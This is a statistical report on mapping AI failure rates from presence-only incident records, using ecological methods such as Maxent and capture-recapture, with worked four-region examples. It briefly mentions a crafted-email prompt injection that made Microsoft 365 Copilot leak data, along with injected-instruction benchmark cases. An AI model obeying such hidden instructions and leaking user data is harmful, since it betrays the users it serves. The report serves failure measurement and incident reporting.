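# Mapping where AI failures lie from presence-only records of observed failures

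## Failure records that leave out the successes

A presence-only record shows where someone found a thing but not where someone looked and didn't find it. The standard example is a museum specimen. A botanist finds a plant, presses it and mounts it on a sheet, with a label giving the place, the date and the collector's name. The label does not list the hillsides where the botanist searched that week without finding the plant, or the ones nobody visited. A museum may hold thousands of these sheets for one species and still have no record of any place where it does not grow.

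Ecologists contrast these records with presence-absence data, which cover every place that someone checked and record whether the species was found there. *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners* (Beery, Cole and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common sources of wildlife data this way. Herbarium sheets are presence-only, as are photographs that volunteers upload to the website iNaturalist when they happen to see something. Camera traps, insect traps and walked survey lines give presence-absence data. So does eBird, a project in which birdwatchers submit a checklist of every species they saw or heard on an outing. The list should be complete, so a species missing from it counts as absent.

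Presence-only records are plentiful because they are easy to obtain. Museums and herbaria already hold them, as *Cumulant-based approximation for fast and efficient prediction for species distribution* (2024) points out, whereas presence-absence data require laborious systematic surveys. Ecologists therefore built methods that work from presence records alone. These belong to a family called species distribution models, which use the measured conditions of a place, such as its rainfall or soil, to score how well it suits a species. One such method is Maxent, short for maximum entropy, which *Neural-Network Maxent* (2026) extends to desert locusts and still describes as widely used.

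Many records of AI failures show that a system failed, and sometimes what it failed on, but leave out the times it did similar work correctly. If ecologists can draw a usable map of a species' range from sightings alone, the same methods might show which kinds of input make an AI model fail. Whether this works depends first on what the failure records contain.

### What AI failure records contain

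A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its faults before someone else does. The attacks that become public are usually the ones that worked. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 487 public records about AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. Of these records, 285 are disclosures and demonstrations by researchers, 110 concern real-world attacks or attempts, and 92 concern failures that no attacker provoked.

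The registry stores a source, a supporting quotation and labels for each record, such as the kind of system, how the problem entered and whether anyone was actually harmed. It does not store the emails that the researchers tried first and Copilot handled safely. Kumar and colleagues warn that people seldom report safeguards that worked, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources give no information on how any safeguard performed. They therefore decline to estimate a failure rate from the registry.

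A user report begins when someone notices a failure and complains. People who report a problem to OpenAI can attach the conversation's ID (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*), which lets the company look up the full exchange. Outsiders see at most the complaint. The company may also hold the conversations that nobody complained about, but it should treat their outcomes as unknown rather than count them as successes, because a user may not notice a wrong answer, or may notice and say nothing.

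The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms in which AI played a part, with entries numbered up to 1,697 by September 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists what editors put in each entry: a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the system involved, who built it, who deployed it and whom it harmed, with the source reports attached. There is no field for the input the system received or for the number of times it did the same job without trouble. Entry 1695, for example, concerns an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments, which reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. The entry has no field for the audio of the appointment or for the number of appointments the scribe wrote up correctly.

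A database entry also requires a specific event with harm or near harm, and editors normally exclude benchmark failures and invented answers that never left testing or private drafting. The archive is therefore a record of consequential failures, and a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acted on does not appear in it. Atherton and McGregor caution that the database supplies no comprehensive denominator for risk rates, and that a lack of records from a country or sector is not evidence that nothing happened there. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* similarly states that the incidents in its collection, which is drawn from news articles, are probably a subset of those that occur. Coverage is also uneven because an event must pass through several filters before it enters a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026)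 lists six, from detection to editorial scope.

Missing inputs are a worse problem for mapping than missing successes. A herbarium sheet records where the plant grew, but many public incident records lack the input needed to place the failure on a map. Ezell and colleagues found that the existing public databases do not collect activity logs, system details or information about tools. Without the prompt, nobody can measure its length or tell what language it was in. Red-team findings and user reports are better sources when they include the prompt.

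### When the successes are on record

Much AI testing produces presence-absence data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version, in which a developer repeatedly draws an input at random, runs the system on it, and marks the output 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it does not. Like a birdwatcher's checklist, the resulting log records absences as well as presences, so the developer can estimate failure rates without a presence-only method. For example, the failure rate for long French prompts is the number of failures among them divided by the number of such prompts in the log. If the log has only a few, ordinary regression on the ones and zeros can improve the estimate by using data from similar inputs.

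To score a model on a benchmark, evaluators run it on every task in a fixed set and report the share it passes. The task-by-task results are presence-absence data, but the score alone shows how often the model fails, not which kinds of task it fails on. A score of 90% could mean that the model fails one in ten tasks of every kind, or that it fails every task of one kind that makes up a tenth of the set.

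Benchmarks also cover only the inputs their makers thought of. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. When Kumar and colleagues matched these cases to their registry, they covered three of its twelve kinds of system. InjecAgent does not test the registry's 92 failures that involved no attacker. The best reason to use failure records is that they come from parts of the input space that a well-counted test may never cover.

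Records of public incidents are fully presence-only, because nobody outside the companies, and often nobody inside, has counted the uses that went well. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives hiring as an example: almost all large employers use screening software, but nobody knows how many decisions AI shapes, because employers do not have to disclose the number and vendors do not report it. Santoro makes an exception for driverless cars, because companies and regulators know the miles driven. But total miles give only an overall crash rate, and a map of crash rates would need the miles driven on each street.

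An informal tester who types prompts into a chat window and saves only the striking failures leaves a presence-only record, even though the tester saw the successes too. Successes can also be lost when logs expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored.

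While a model remains available, anyone can collect the successes missing from its failure record by running new prompts, often cheaply. This is no longer possible once the developer withdraws the model. Ezell and colleagues stress that reconstructing an incident requires the same model version and runtime environment. A brand name does not guarantee either, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. Tests of the current product therefore cannot supply the successes missing from the old one's record.

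New reporting rules could change some of this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses and that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. Reports of near misses would add more presence-only records, and only the preserved data could supply the missing successes.

### From species to failures

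The input space is the set of all inputs a model could receive, described by chosen features. A feature is a measured property of an input, such as its language or length. Ecologists call this a covariate. Testing effort is the number of inputs of each kind tried by people or programs that would have recorded a failure if they had encountered one.

| In ecology | In AI testing |
|---|---|
| Species | Failure type, such as an invented citation |
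| Site | Input |
| Environmental variable | Feature |
| Collector | Tester, or a user who reports failures |
| Specimen or sighting | Recorded failure |
| Search effort | Testing effort |

The notation for mapping species can also describe a map of AI failures. Beery and colleagues write *x* for a place and time, *h*(*x*) for the list of environmental measurements there, and *f*(*h*(*x*)) for the model's score, a number between 0 and 1. Each record is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *y* is 1 for a presence and 0 for an absence. For AI failures, *x* is a prompt, *h*(*x*) is its features, and *y* = 1 marks a failure. A presence-only collection contains only the pairs with *y* = 1.

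The analogy with species records is looser in substance. A prompt's position depends entirely on the features chosen to describe it, so choosing different features changes the whole map, whereas a site has the same coordinates whatever anyone measures there. Failure types are also less settled than species. Li and colleagues let the developer decide when two failures are the same, using either a fixed list or a measure of similarity. Finally, an oak recorded at a site will still be there at a second look, but a model may answer the same prompt badly once and well the next time, so a failure "at" an input has to mean a probability of failing there.

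As of December 2026, no known published study fits Maxent, or any other presence-only species distribution model, to records of AI failures. Any account of how such a model would perform on them is inferred from ecology, statistics or AI studies with other aims.

Testers have borrowed other tools from ecology. *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", concerns fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. It treats those inputs as a survey sample and uses ecologists' estimators to judge how much of the program's behaviour remains undiscovered. For AI systems, Li and colleagues put an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a failure unlike any seen so far, so that a developer can decide when to stop testing. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture, a method ecologists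 use to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between repeated catches. These methods address how much is still unseen, but they do not locate failures in the input space.

The closest work to a failure map is on traffic. Researchers have already applied Maxent to events as well as organisms, using it to map where vehicles hit animals. *How Built Environments Shape Robotaxi Crashes in San Francisco*, a small web project by Wang, Jiang and Jun, predicts crash density from features such as population and building density. It uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and does not mention miles driven. A block with a high predicted crash density may therefore be dangerous for robotaxis, or many robotaxis may simply drive there. *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (2025) models how severe the recorded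 crashes were, not where crashes are likely.

### The four-region example

We can test each method on a simple example where we know the true failure rates. Suppose an assistant receives prompts that are either in English or in another language, and either short or long, so that the input space has four regions. The failure rate is 1% for short English prompts, four times as high if the prompt is long, and twice as high if it is in another language. These figures are made up, but Ezell and colleagues cite evaluations in which models succeeded at tasks in English and failed at them in other languages.

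Testers try 10,000 prompts and record every failure they meet. Nine in ten of their prompts are in English.

| Region | True failure rate | Prompts tried | Expected failure records | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 28% |
| English, long | 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 56% |
| Other language, short | 2% | 750 | 15 | 7% |
| Other language, long | 8% | 250 | 20 | 9% |

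Each expected count is the failure rate times the number of prompts tried. Real counts would vary around these averages. In the last region, for instance, about seven runs in ten would give between 16 and 24 failures.

With the full log, anyone can calculate the failure rates by division. For example, 20 failures in 250 tries is 8%. If the testers kept only the failures, they would have 215 prompts, each with its language and length, but not the true rates or the number of prompts tried. Long prompts in other languages have the highest failure rate but make up only 9% of these failures, a third as many as short English prompts, which have the lowest rate.

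## What the records can and cannot determine

A region of the input space can have many failure records because the assistant often fails there, or because testers tried many prompts there. We cannot tell these causes apart from the 215 records in the four-region example, and more records of the same kind would not help. The argument for this has three premises.

Each kind of input *x* has a failure rate *r*(*x*). A failure enters the record only if someone tries the input, notices the failure and reports it, which happens with probability *s*(*x*). Because the record contains only reported failures, the expected number of records for each kind of input is proportional to *r*(*x*)*s*(*x*). Any other values of *r*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) with the same product would give the same expected number of records.

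Suppose that each of the four regions contains a million possible prompts. The testers tried 6,000 of the short English ones, so *s*(*x*) is 0.6% there. If the assistant fails on 1% of the million, that is 10,000 failures, and the testers would record 0.6% of them, or 60.

### The thinned Poisson model

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, put this argument in statistical form. They treat sightings of a species as a Poisson point process, a model of points that fall at random over a map. An intensity, λ(*x*), sets how densely they fall. The number of points in any area follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the total intensity over that area, and the counts in areas that do not overlap are independent. The animals themselves form a denser process of the same kind, with an intensity that Fithian and Hastie write as λ̃(*x*).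 People see and report each animal with probability *s*(*x*), which thins the process:

λ(*x*) = λ̃(*x*) · *s*(*x*)

For AI failures, *r*(*x*) takes the place of λ̃(*x*). The model assumes that people record or miss each failure independently of the others, but testers copy prompts that worked for somebody else, so one published attack can lead to a hundred near-identical records. The model also does not account for false reports, such as a complaint about a correct answer.

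Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values would always produce different patterns of data, so that enough data would determine its value. The failure rate is not identifiable from the records alone. Each cell below gives a failure rate and the number of prompts tried, and all three versions of the example produce the same records.

| Region | Original example | Half the failure rates, twice the testing | Same failure rate everywhere | Expected records |
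|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1% of 6,000 | 0.5% of 12,000 | 2% of 3,000 | 60 |
| English, long | 4% of 3,000 | 2% of 6,000 | 2% of 6,000 | 120 |
| Other language, short | 2% of 750 | 1% of 1,500 | 2% of 750 | 15 |
| Other language, long | 8% of 250 | 4% of 500 | 2% of 1,000 | 20 |

The three versions have the same averages, and under the Poisson model they also give every possible set of records the same probability. So no one could tell from the records alone whether the assistant fails half as often as in the original example, or whether length and language matter at all.

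### What even testing would reveal

Suppose instead that the testers had tried 2,500 prompts in each region, so that *s* was the same everywhere. They would expect 25, 100, 50 and 200 failures, which are in the same ratio as the true failure rates, 1 : 4 : 2 : 8. The counts still don't determine the rates themselves, because an assistant that failed half as often would give the same expected counts if the testers had tried 5,000 prompts in each region. Fithian and Hastie likewise conclude that presence-only data on species give only relative rates of occurrence, even if people are equally likely to report an animal wherever it is.

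They write the intensity as λ(*x*) = exp(α + β·*x*), where *x* now stands for the list of features, β holds one slope per feature and α is a constant that sets the overall level. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood always sets α so that the expected number of points equals the number of records. The slopes describe how the records spread over the features, and α only reflects how many records there are. In the evenly tested example, the slope is log 4 (about 1.39) for length and log 2 (about 0.69) for another language. Doubling the testing would raise α by log 2 and leave both slopes unchanged.

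The number of records can be informative when several collections were made with similar effort. If the same testers ran the same prompts on two assistants and recorded 100 failures of one and 200 of the other, the second fails about twice as often. Fithian and Hastie point out that this is also a relative rate, between collections instead of places.

AI systems are rarely tested evenly, and koala sightings illustrate the problem this causes. Reported sightings cluster near roads and cities, probably more because of where people go than where koalas live. Suppose that where koalas live depends only on elevation, and that the chance of a koala being reported depends only on its distance from a road. An analyst who adjusts for roads can then still learn which elevations koalas prefer. But the analyst cannot tell from the sightings whether koalas avoid roads, because a lack of sightings far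 from a road could result from a shortage of either koalas or people there.

The same happens in the four-region example. If the testers tried 4,500 short and 4,500 long prompts in English, and 500 of each in other languages, they would expect 45 failures on short prompts and 180 on long ones in English, and 10 and 40 in other languages. Long prompts have four times as many records as short ones in both languages, which matches the true effect of length. But prompts in other languages have less than a quarter as many records as English prompts of the same length, although their failure rate is twice as high. In the original example the testers also tried fewer long prompts than short ones, so the records misstate the effect of length too. Long prompts have only 2 times as many records as short ones in English, and 1.33 times as many in other languages.

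Anyone who uses this workaround has to know from another source that length did not influence the testers, because that cannot be determined from the records. Fithian and Hastie add that if the formula omits a necessary term, adjusting for a feature such as road distance may leave some of the bias and can even increase it.

### Why the size of the unit matters

Ecologists often map the "probability of occurrence" of a species, and Fithian and Hastie ask what counts as an occurrence. On one such map, of the willow tit in Switzerland, it means that at least one bird is present along a survey path through a square kilometre. The probability would be higher for squares two kilometres wide and lower for squares 100 metres wide. Because the probability depends on the size of the square as well as on the land, Fithian and Hastie recommend printing that size beside the map.

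They prefer to estimate an intensity, the expected number of animals per unit of area. If Λ(*A*) is the expected number in an area *A*, the Poisson model gives the chance of at least one as 1 − exp(−Λ(*A*)), so one intensity map gives the probability for a square of any size. Presence-only records don't specify a square size. A method that estimated a probability of occurrence from them without choosing a size would have to give the same answer for a large square and a small one, which makes no sense.

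A statement that a region of prompts "contains a failure" has the same fault. In a batch of ten short English prompts, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. For ten long prompts in another language, it is 57%. With batches of 100, the figures are 63% and more than 99.9%, and with batches of 1,000, a failure is almost certain in both regions. The larger the batch, the more alike the safest and riskiest regions look, so even a comparison between them depends on batch size. Each region of a million prompts contains a failure, so a developer cannot use that fact to decide where to look.

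Prompts are separate units, so measuring a failure rate per prompt doesn't require dividing them into arbitrary squares, as mapping land does. Longer tasks do require a choice of unit, because failures can be counted per run or per step. If an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and its mistakes are independent, a run of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. A record of failed runs and a record of failed steps would therefore give different rates, and even different relative rates, for the same agent.

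### The dispute over the overall rate

Some ecologists think presence-only data can determine a species' prevalence, the share of all sites where the species is present. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the overall failure rate.

Royle and colleagues (2012), in *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data*, argue that occurrence probability is identifiable by ordinary likelihood methods if sampling is random and the chance of detecting the species is constant. They attribute ecologists' reliance on Maxent to the belief that occurrence probability is not identifiable, and they describe Maxent's output as a poorly defined index. In their comparison, Maxent's predictions were extremely low relative to those of a logistic regression fitted to full presence-absence data. They also concede that many museum and herbarium collections may not be random samples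 of presences.

The case for estimating the level goes back to a method that Lele and Keim published in 2006. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone (2022), in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, set out how it works. The analyst has the recorded presences and some background points, which are a random sample of sites with measured features but no note of whether the species is there. The analyst also picks a formula *p*(*x*) for the probability of presence. The method then finds the version of the formula that maximises

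Σ log [ *p*(*x*) / average of *p* over the background points ]

where the sum runs over the recorded presences. Doubling *p* everywhere doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction and leaves the result unchanged. The data therefore cannot choose between *p* and 2*p*, and only the formula can.

The usual formula is the logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially while the probability is low and levels off as it approaches 1. Halving every probability on a logistic curve produces a curve that is not logistic, so assuming the logistic form rules out the halved version. The bend in the curve then shows how near the probability is to 1. Wang and colleagues report that the method's supporters require that the logarithm of *p* not be a linear function of the features and that the features not all be categorical.

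In 2013 Hastie and Fithian criticized the reliance on the curve. Their counterexample, as Wang and colleagues recount it, was a logistic curve scaled down so that the probability never reaches 1. If a species is present at only half of its best sites, its records have the same pattern as those of a species with the full-height curve. The method would return the full-height curve, with every probability twice its true value, however many records there were. Phillips and Elith also argued against absolute estimates that year, and they too held that an analyst has to know the prevalence beforehand.

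Solymos and Lele (2015) defend the approach in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*. They acknowledge that their earlier papers on surveys with a single visit per site did not state the necessary conditions, but deny that needing these conditions makes the method irrelevant in practice. They also propose a way to check one of the conditions from richer survey data. Wang and colleagues tested the 2006 method on simulated species, using curves from Solymos and Lele's paper so that the conditions held, and found that it still often performed poorly.

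A Bayesian version also depends on the assumed curve. In *Bayesian Modeling and MCMC Computation in Linear Logistic Regression for Presence-only Data*, Divino, Golini and colleagues (2013) estimate an unknown prevalence and test their procedure on 24,000 simulated datasets. They advise estimating the prevalence only where the assumed curve makes it identifiable, as a logistic curve with a linear formula does. They also cite an earlier finding that the prevalence and the constant in the formula are hard to estimate together, because a change in one can largely offset a change in the other.

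The two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about how far to trust the logistic curve. There is little reason to trust it for AI failures. In the four-region example both features are categories, so even the method's supporters would not expect it to work. Measuring length in words would fix that, but low failure rates would still be a problem, because the low end of a logistic curve is nearly exponential and the difference is too small to detect.

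Two logistic curves can produce nearly the same records even when one has about half the failure rate of the other. On the first curve, the odds of failure at four prompt lengths are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, which means failure rates from 1.0% to 7.4%. The second starts at half the odds and multiplies them by 1.977 at each step instead of 2, so the assistant fails about half as often at every length. If each length is tested equally, the share of the failures found at any one length differs between the curves by less than 0.2 percentage points. Telling the two apart by even two standard errors would take more than 300,000 recorded failures, and a small error in the assumed shape of the curve would outweigh the difference. The curve also may not level off at 1, since a model that varies its answers may fail only half the time on its worst kind of prompt.

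### Positive-unlabeled learning

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name positive-unlabeled learning. They train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, on some cases known to be positive and others whose class is unrecorded. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) gives the example of medicines' side effects, since a patient who reported none may still have had one. A company's log of conversations, some with complaints attached, has this form. An outsider with published failures and a separate sample of ordinary prompts has data in the variant form that corresponds to ecologists' presences and background points.

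The simplest methods assume that every positive case has the same chance of receiving a label, whatever its features. Researchers call this "selected completely at random", and in this report's notation it means that *s*(*x*) is constant. The labelled positives then have the same mix of features as all positives. Ecologists make the same assumption. *Presence-only modeling using MAXENT* (Yackulic et al., 2013) states that one condition for reliable inference is that detectability does not vary with the features that determine where the species occurs.

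With the original four-region records, equal labelling gives relative failure rates of 1 : 2 : 0.25 : 0.33 instead of 1 : 4 : 2 : 8. Long prompts in other languages seem to fail a third as often as short English ones, but they actually fail eight times as often. The estimate is too low by a factor of 24, and the testers tried exactly 24 times as many short English prompts as long prompts in other languages.

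Teisseyre and colleagues consider equal labelling unlikely in many situations. For instance, patients' willingness to report a side effect may depend on their age. A weaker assumption lets the chance of a label vary with the recorded features, but the analyst then has to estimate how. If the chance depends on an unrecorded variable, they consider modelling impossible until that variable becomes available.

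Equal labelling can also be tested. A classifier first picks out the unlabelled cases most likely to be positive, enough to bring the total, with those already labelled, to the expected number of positives. A program then repeatedly assigns artificial labels at random across all these cases, at a constant rate, and measures how much the mix of features in the labelled group varies by chance. If the mix under the real labels differs by more than this, equal labelling probably does not hold.

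The test requires knowing the overall share of positives, which someone with only failure records does not know. Some outside information of this kind is unavoidable, because any set of records is consistent with equal labelling if the analyst can assume that failure rates follow the density of the records.

Not knowing the share of positives also limits what a classifier can achieve. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) show in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* that a learner without this information can succeed under equal labelling if some available classifier makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the best general guarantee is an error rate near (1 − *q*)/*q* times that of the best available classifier, where *q* is the share of positives and is below one half. AI failures fall under the second case whenever a model can fail on a prompt once and succeed the next time. In the four-region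 example, with equal numbers of prompts from each region, *q* is the average failure rate of 3.75%. The model fails on no kind of prompt more than half the time, so the best classifier predicts success for every prompt and is wrong 3.75% of the time. Since (1 − *q*)/*q* is about 25.7, the guarantee is only that the error rate will be no more than about 96%, which is useless.

To estimate the share of positives, researchers often rely on cases that are certain to be positive. Suppose an ecologist trains a classifier to tell 100 recorded presences from 1,000 background points, and it gives even odds at sites where the species is always present. The background must then contain as many presences as the record, 100, so the prevalence is 10%. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues treated the highest-scoring tenth of sites as certain. This works if the species is always present at those sites.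 In the evenly tested example, the method would treat the riskiest prompts as certain to fail, so it would estimate their failure rate at 100% instead of 8%, and the overall rate at 47% instead of 3.75%.

Wang and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. An analyst need only know the true probability at some sites, and it can be less than 1. If a tester establishes that long prompts in other languages fail 8% of the time, the ratio 1 : 4 : 2 : 8 determines the other three rates.

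### Recovering the level

The direct remedy is the random testing that Li and colleagues describe, because it records successes as well as failures. Ecologists do the equivalent to measure prevalence, and *Integrating habitat-masked range maps with quantifications of prevalence* describes two methods. Where surveyors have made exhaustive inventories at many suitable sites, they divide the number of sites where they found the species by the number they visited. Otherwise, they survey the same sites repeatedly by a standard method so that they can estimate how often they overlook the species.

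A random sample of 400 prompts, drawn equally from the four regions, should contain 15 failures at the average rate of 3.75%. If it did, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 2.3% to 6.1%. The sample would be too small to map the regions by itself, since it should include only one failure on a short English prompt. But it would be enough to estimate the failure rate in every region when combined with the relative rates from even testing.

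A random sample cannot correct a map distorted by uneven testing. If an analyst scaled the original records to an average of 3.75%, short English prompts would appear to fail 4.2% of the time instead of 1%, and long prompts in other languages 1.4% instead of 8%. The average also depends on which prompts the sample represents. The same assistant fails on 2.15% of prompts in the testers' own mix.

Overlap between independent observers can also supply the missing level. Suppose two reviewers read the same 10,000 conversations. One finds 120 failures, the other finds 100, and 60 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 60 of the second's 100, so the first reviewer's chance of catching a failure is about 60%. If 120 is 60% of the total, there are 200 failures, 40 of which neither reviewer found. This is the simplest form of capture-recapture, and the overlap provides an estimate of *s*.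 The failure rate, here 2%, can be calculated only because the number of conversations is known.

The calculation underestimates the total if the reviewers tend to miss the same failures. Suppose 100 of the 200 failures are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other 100 are subtle and each reviewer catches 10%. Each reviewer then finds 100 failures, and about 82 appear on both lists. The estimate is 122, far below the true 200, and the large overlap makes it look trustworthy.

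*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* shows both outcomes on AI agents, although it counts all the actions an agent took rather than its failures. In its main experiment, software replayed recorded agent sessions while the components that relayed the logs stopped and restarted, losing some records. A separate ledger kept the true count. The estimate compared two kinds of log with the final state of the system the agents had worked on. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. The experiment excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults, and counting them all as misses gives 269 of 300. Without the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed records from both kinds of log.

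In other tests with simulated losses, estimates failed without any sign in the output. When the logs lost a fifth more records of the actions that the final state could not show, the interval contained the true value in only 19% of repeats but was barely wider than before. When the logs lost runs of 12 consecutive actions, the interval contained the true value in 56% of repeats. Some estimates also failed when records were matched by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier. The study therefore recommends that auditors check how the logs are produced.

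These results suggest that two red teams working from the same list of attacks would make a poor pair of observers of AI failures. User complaints and an automatic checker run over the same conversations would be a better pair, and conversation IDs would allow exact matching. But if users and the checker both tend to miss fluent wrong answers, the estimate will be too low, and the error will not be detectable from the overlap.

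## How the maximum-entropy model works

Maxent estimates how failures are distributed over the input space. Given that the assistant has failed on some prompt, Maxent assigns each possible prompt a probability of being the one it failed on. These probabilities add up to 1 over the whole input space. If long prompts have a total probability of 80%, Maxent estimates that 80% of failures occur on long prompts, which doesn't mean that the assistant fails on 80% of long prompts. Phillips, Dudik and Schapire draw this distinction for species in *Maximum entropy modeling of species geographic distributions*. The method estimates the probability of a map cell given that the species is present, not the probability that the species is present given the cell's environment.

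The maximum-entropy principle comes from statistical mechanics, where Jaynes set it out in 1957. Phillips, Dudík and Schapire (2004) applied it to wildlife in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Species Distribution Modeling*. They treated sightings as independent draws from an unknown distribution over the cells of a map, and tried to estimate that distribution from a hundred draws or fewer.

### Fitting the four-region example

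When testers try 2,500 prompts in each region, they expect 25, 100, 50 and 200 failures, or 375 in total. Each failure has a length feature, which is 1 if the prompt is long and 0 otherwise, and a language feature, which is 1 if the prompt is in another language and 0 otherwise. Over the 375 failures, the length feature averages 0.8 because 300 are on long prompts, and the language feature averages two thirds because 250 are on prompts in another language.

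Maxent requires the fitted distribution to have these same averages. Phillips and colleagues reason that a small set of records may look nothing like the true distribution, since most map cells have no record, but that an average over the records should be close to the true average.

More than one distribution over the four regions matches the two averages. Each distribution below puts 80% of failures on long prompts and two thirds in other languages.

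| Region | Length matters more in English | Length matters equally | Length matters more in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| English, long | 30.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Other language, short | 16.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Other language, long | 50.0% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Entropy | 1.120 | 1.137 | 1.078 |

Maxent selects the distribution with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

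H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

The sum runs over all the possibilities, here the four regions. Entropy is 0 if one region has all the failures, and is highest, at log 4 (about 1.386), if each region has a quarter of them. Of all the distributions that match the two averages, the one in the middle column has the greatest entropy.

Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) justify this choice in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* by arguing that any other distribution would impose constraints without evidence. In the left-hand column, for example, long prompts have 9 times as many failures as short ones in English but 3 times as many in other languages. The two averages do not support that difference.

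The middle column can also be calculated by hand. The only way to change the four shares without changing the averages is to subtract the same amount from the shares for long English prompts and short prompts in other languages, and add that amount to each of the other two shares, or the reverse. Entropy is highest when the ratio of long to short is the same in both languages. Since 80% of failures are on long prompts, that ratio must be 4 to 1. By the same argument, the ratio of other languages to English must be 2 to 1. This puts the four shares in the ratio 1 : 4 : 2 : 8, which matches the true failure rates.

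With any number of features, the solution has the form

*p*(*x*) = exp(*b*·*x*) / *Z*

Here *x* stands for an input's list of features, *b* holds one coefficient per feature, and *b*·*x* is the sum of each feature times its coefficient. *Z* is the total of exp(*b*·*x*) over all inputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The form follows from calculus. With a multiplier for each constraint, setting the derivative of the entropy to zero gives

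−log *p*(*x*) − 1 + *c* + *b*·*x* = 0

where *c* is a constant. The logarithm of *p*(*x*) is therefore a constant plus *b*·*x*. In the example, the coefficients are log 4 for length and log 2 for language. Nobody can add up *Z* over every possible prompt, so in practice the sum runs over the background points, a sample of inputs that the analyst has to choose with care.

Maxent selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that match the recorded averages. Maximum likelihood, a more familiar statistical method, gives the same answer, because that distribution also makes the recorded failures most probable among all distributions of this exponential form. Phillips and colleagues note this equivalence, citing an earlier proof.

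Their fitting procedure is simple enough to run on paper. It starts with all coefficients at zero, which spreads the failures evenly. At each step it takes the feature whose fitted average is furthest from the recorded one and adds to its coefficient

log [ *m*(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *m*)*q*) ]

where *m* is the recorded average and *q* the fitted one. In the example, length comes first. Its recorded average is 0.8 and its fitted average is 0.5, so the step adds log 4. The second step adds log 2 for language, and then both averages match. When features are correlated, correcting one average disturbs the others, and the procedure has to go round many times.

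### Squares, products and hinges

The fit above was exact because length multiplies the failure rate by 4 in both languages. Suppose instead that the assistant failed on 16% of long prompts in other languages. The same testing would then produce 25, 100, 50 and 400 failures, in the ratio 1 : 4 : 2 : 16. But a Maxent model with only the two original features would give 1 : 6.7 : 3.6 : 24, because it has to use a single multiplier for length when the true multiplier is 4 in English and 8 in other languages.

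Adding a derived feature, one calculated from the existing features, fixes this. Here it is the product of length and language, which is 1 for long prompts in other languages and 0 for all other prompts. Its average over the failures is 400 out of 575, and when the fitted distribution must also match that average, all four shares are correct.

Other derived features help when a measurement is numeric, such as length in words. With length alone, the fitted failure rate can only rise or fall by a constant percentage for each extra word. Adding the square of length allows a peak, such as when an assistant fails most on medium-length prompts. A threshold feature is 0 up to a chosen length and 1 beyond it, which suits a sudden jump in failures. A hinge feature is 0 up to a chosen length and then rises in a straight line, which suits failures that gradually become more common past, say, 2,000 words.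 The standard Maxent software generates all of these features automatically, according to Fithian and Hastie.

Phillips and colleagues measured how much derived features help on 12 species from a survey of North American breeding birds. They fitted each model to half the records and tested it on the other half using AUC, which here is the chance that the model scores a random test record above a random map cell with no record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding squares raised the AUC for all 12 species. For the warbling vireo it rose from 0.644 to 0.836, and adding products as well raised it only to 0.840.

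### Few records and many features

An average over a handful of failures can be far from the true average, and a model that matches it exactly will reproduce the accident. Maxent therefore allows some slack. The fitted average of feature *j* has to come within a tolerance *t*ⱼ of the recorded average, and Phillips and colleagues set

*t*ⱼ = *c* · *s*ⱼ / √*n*

where *s*ⱼ is the standard deviation of the feature over the records, *n* is the number of records, and *c* is a setting chosen by the analyst. The tolerance shrinks as records accumulate. This slack is mathematically the same as a penalty on large coefficients, because the resulting distribution is the one of exponential form that maximises

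average of log *p* over the records − Σ *t*ⱼ |*b*ⱼ|

If a feature does too little to improve the fit, its coefficient is exactly zero and it drops out of the model.

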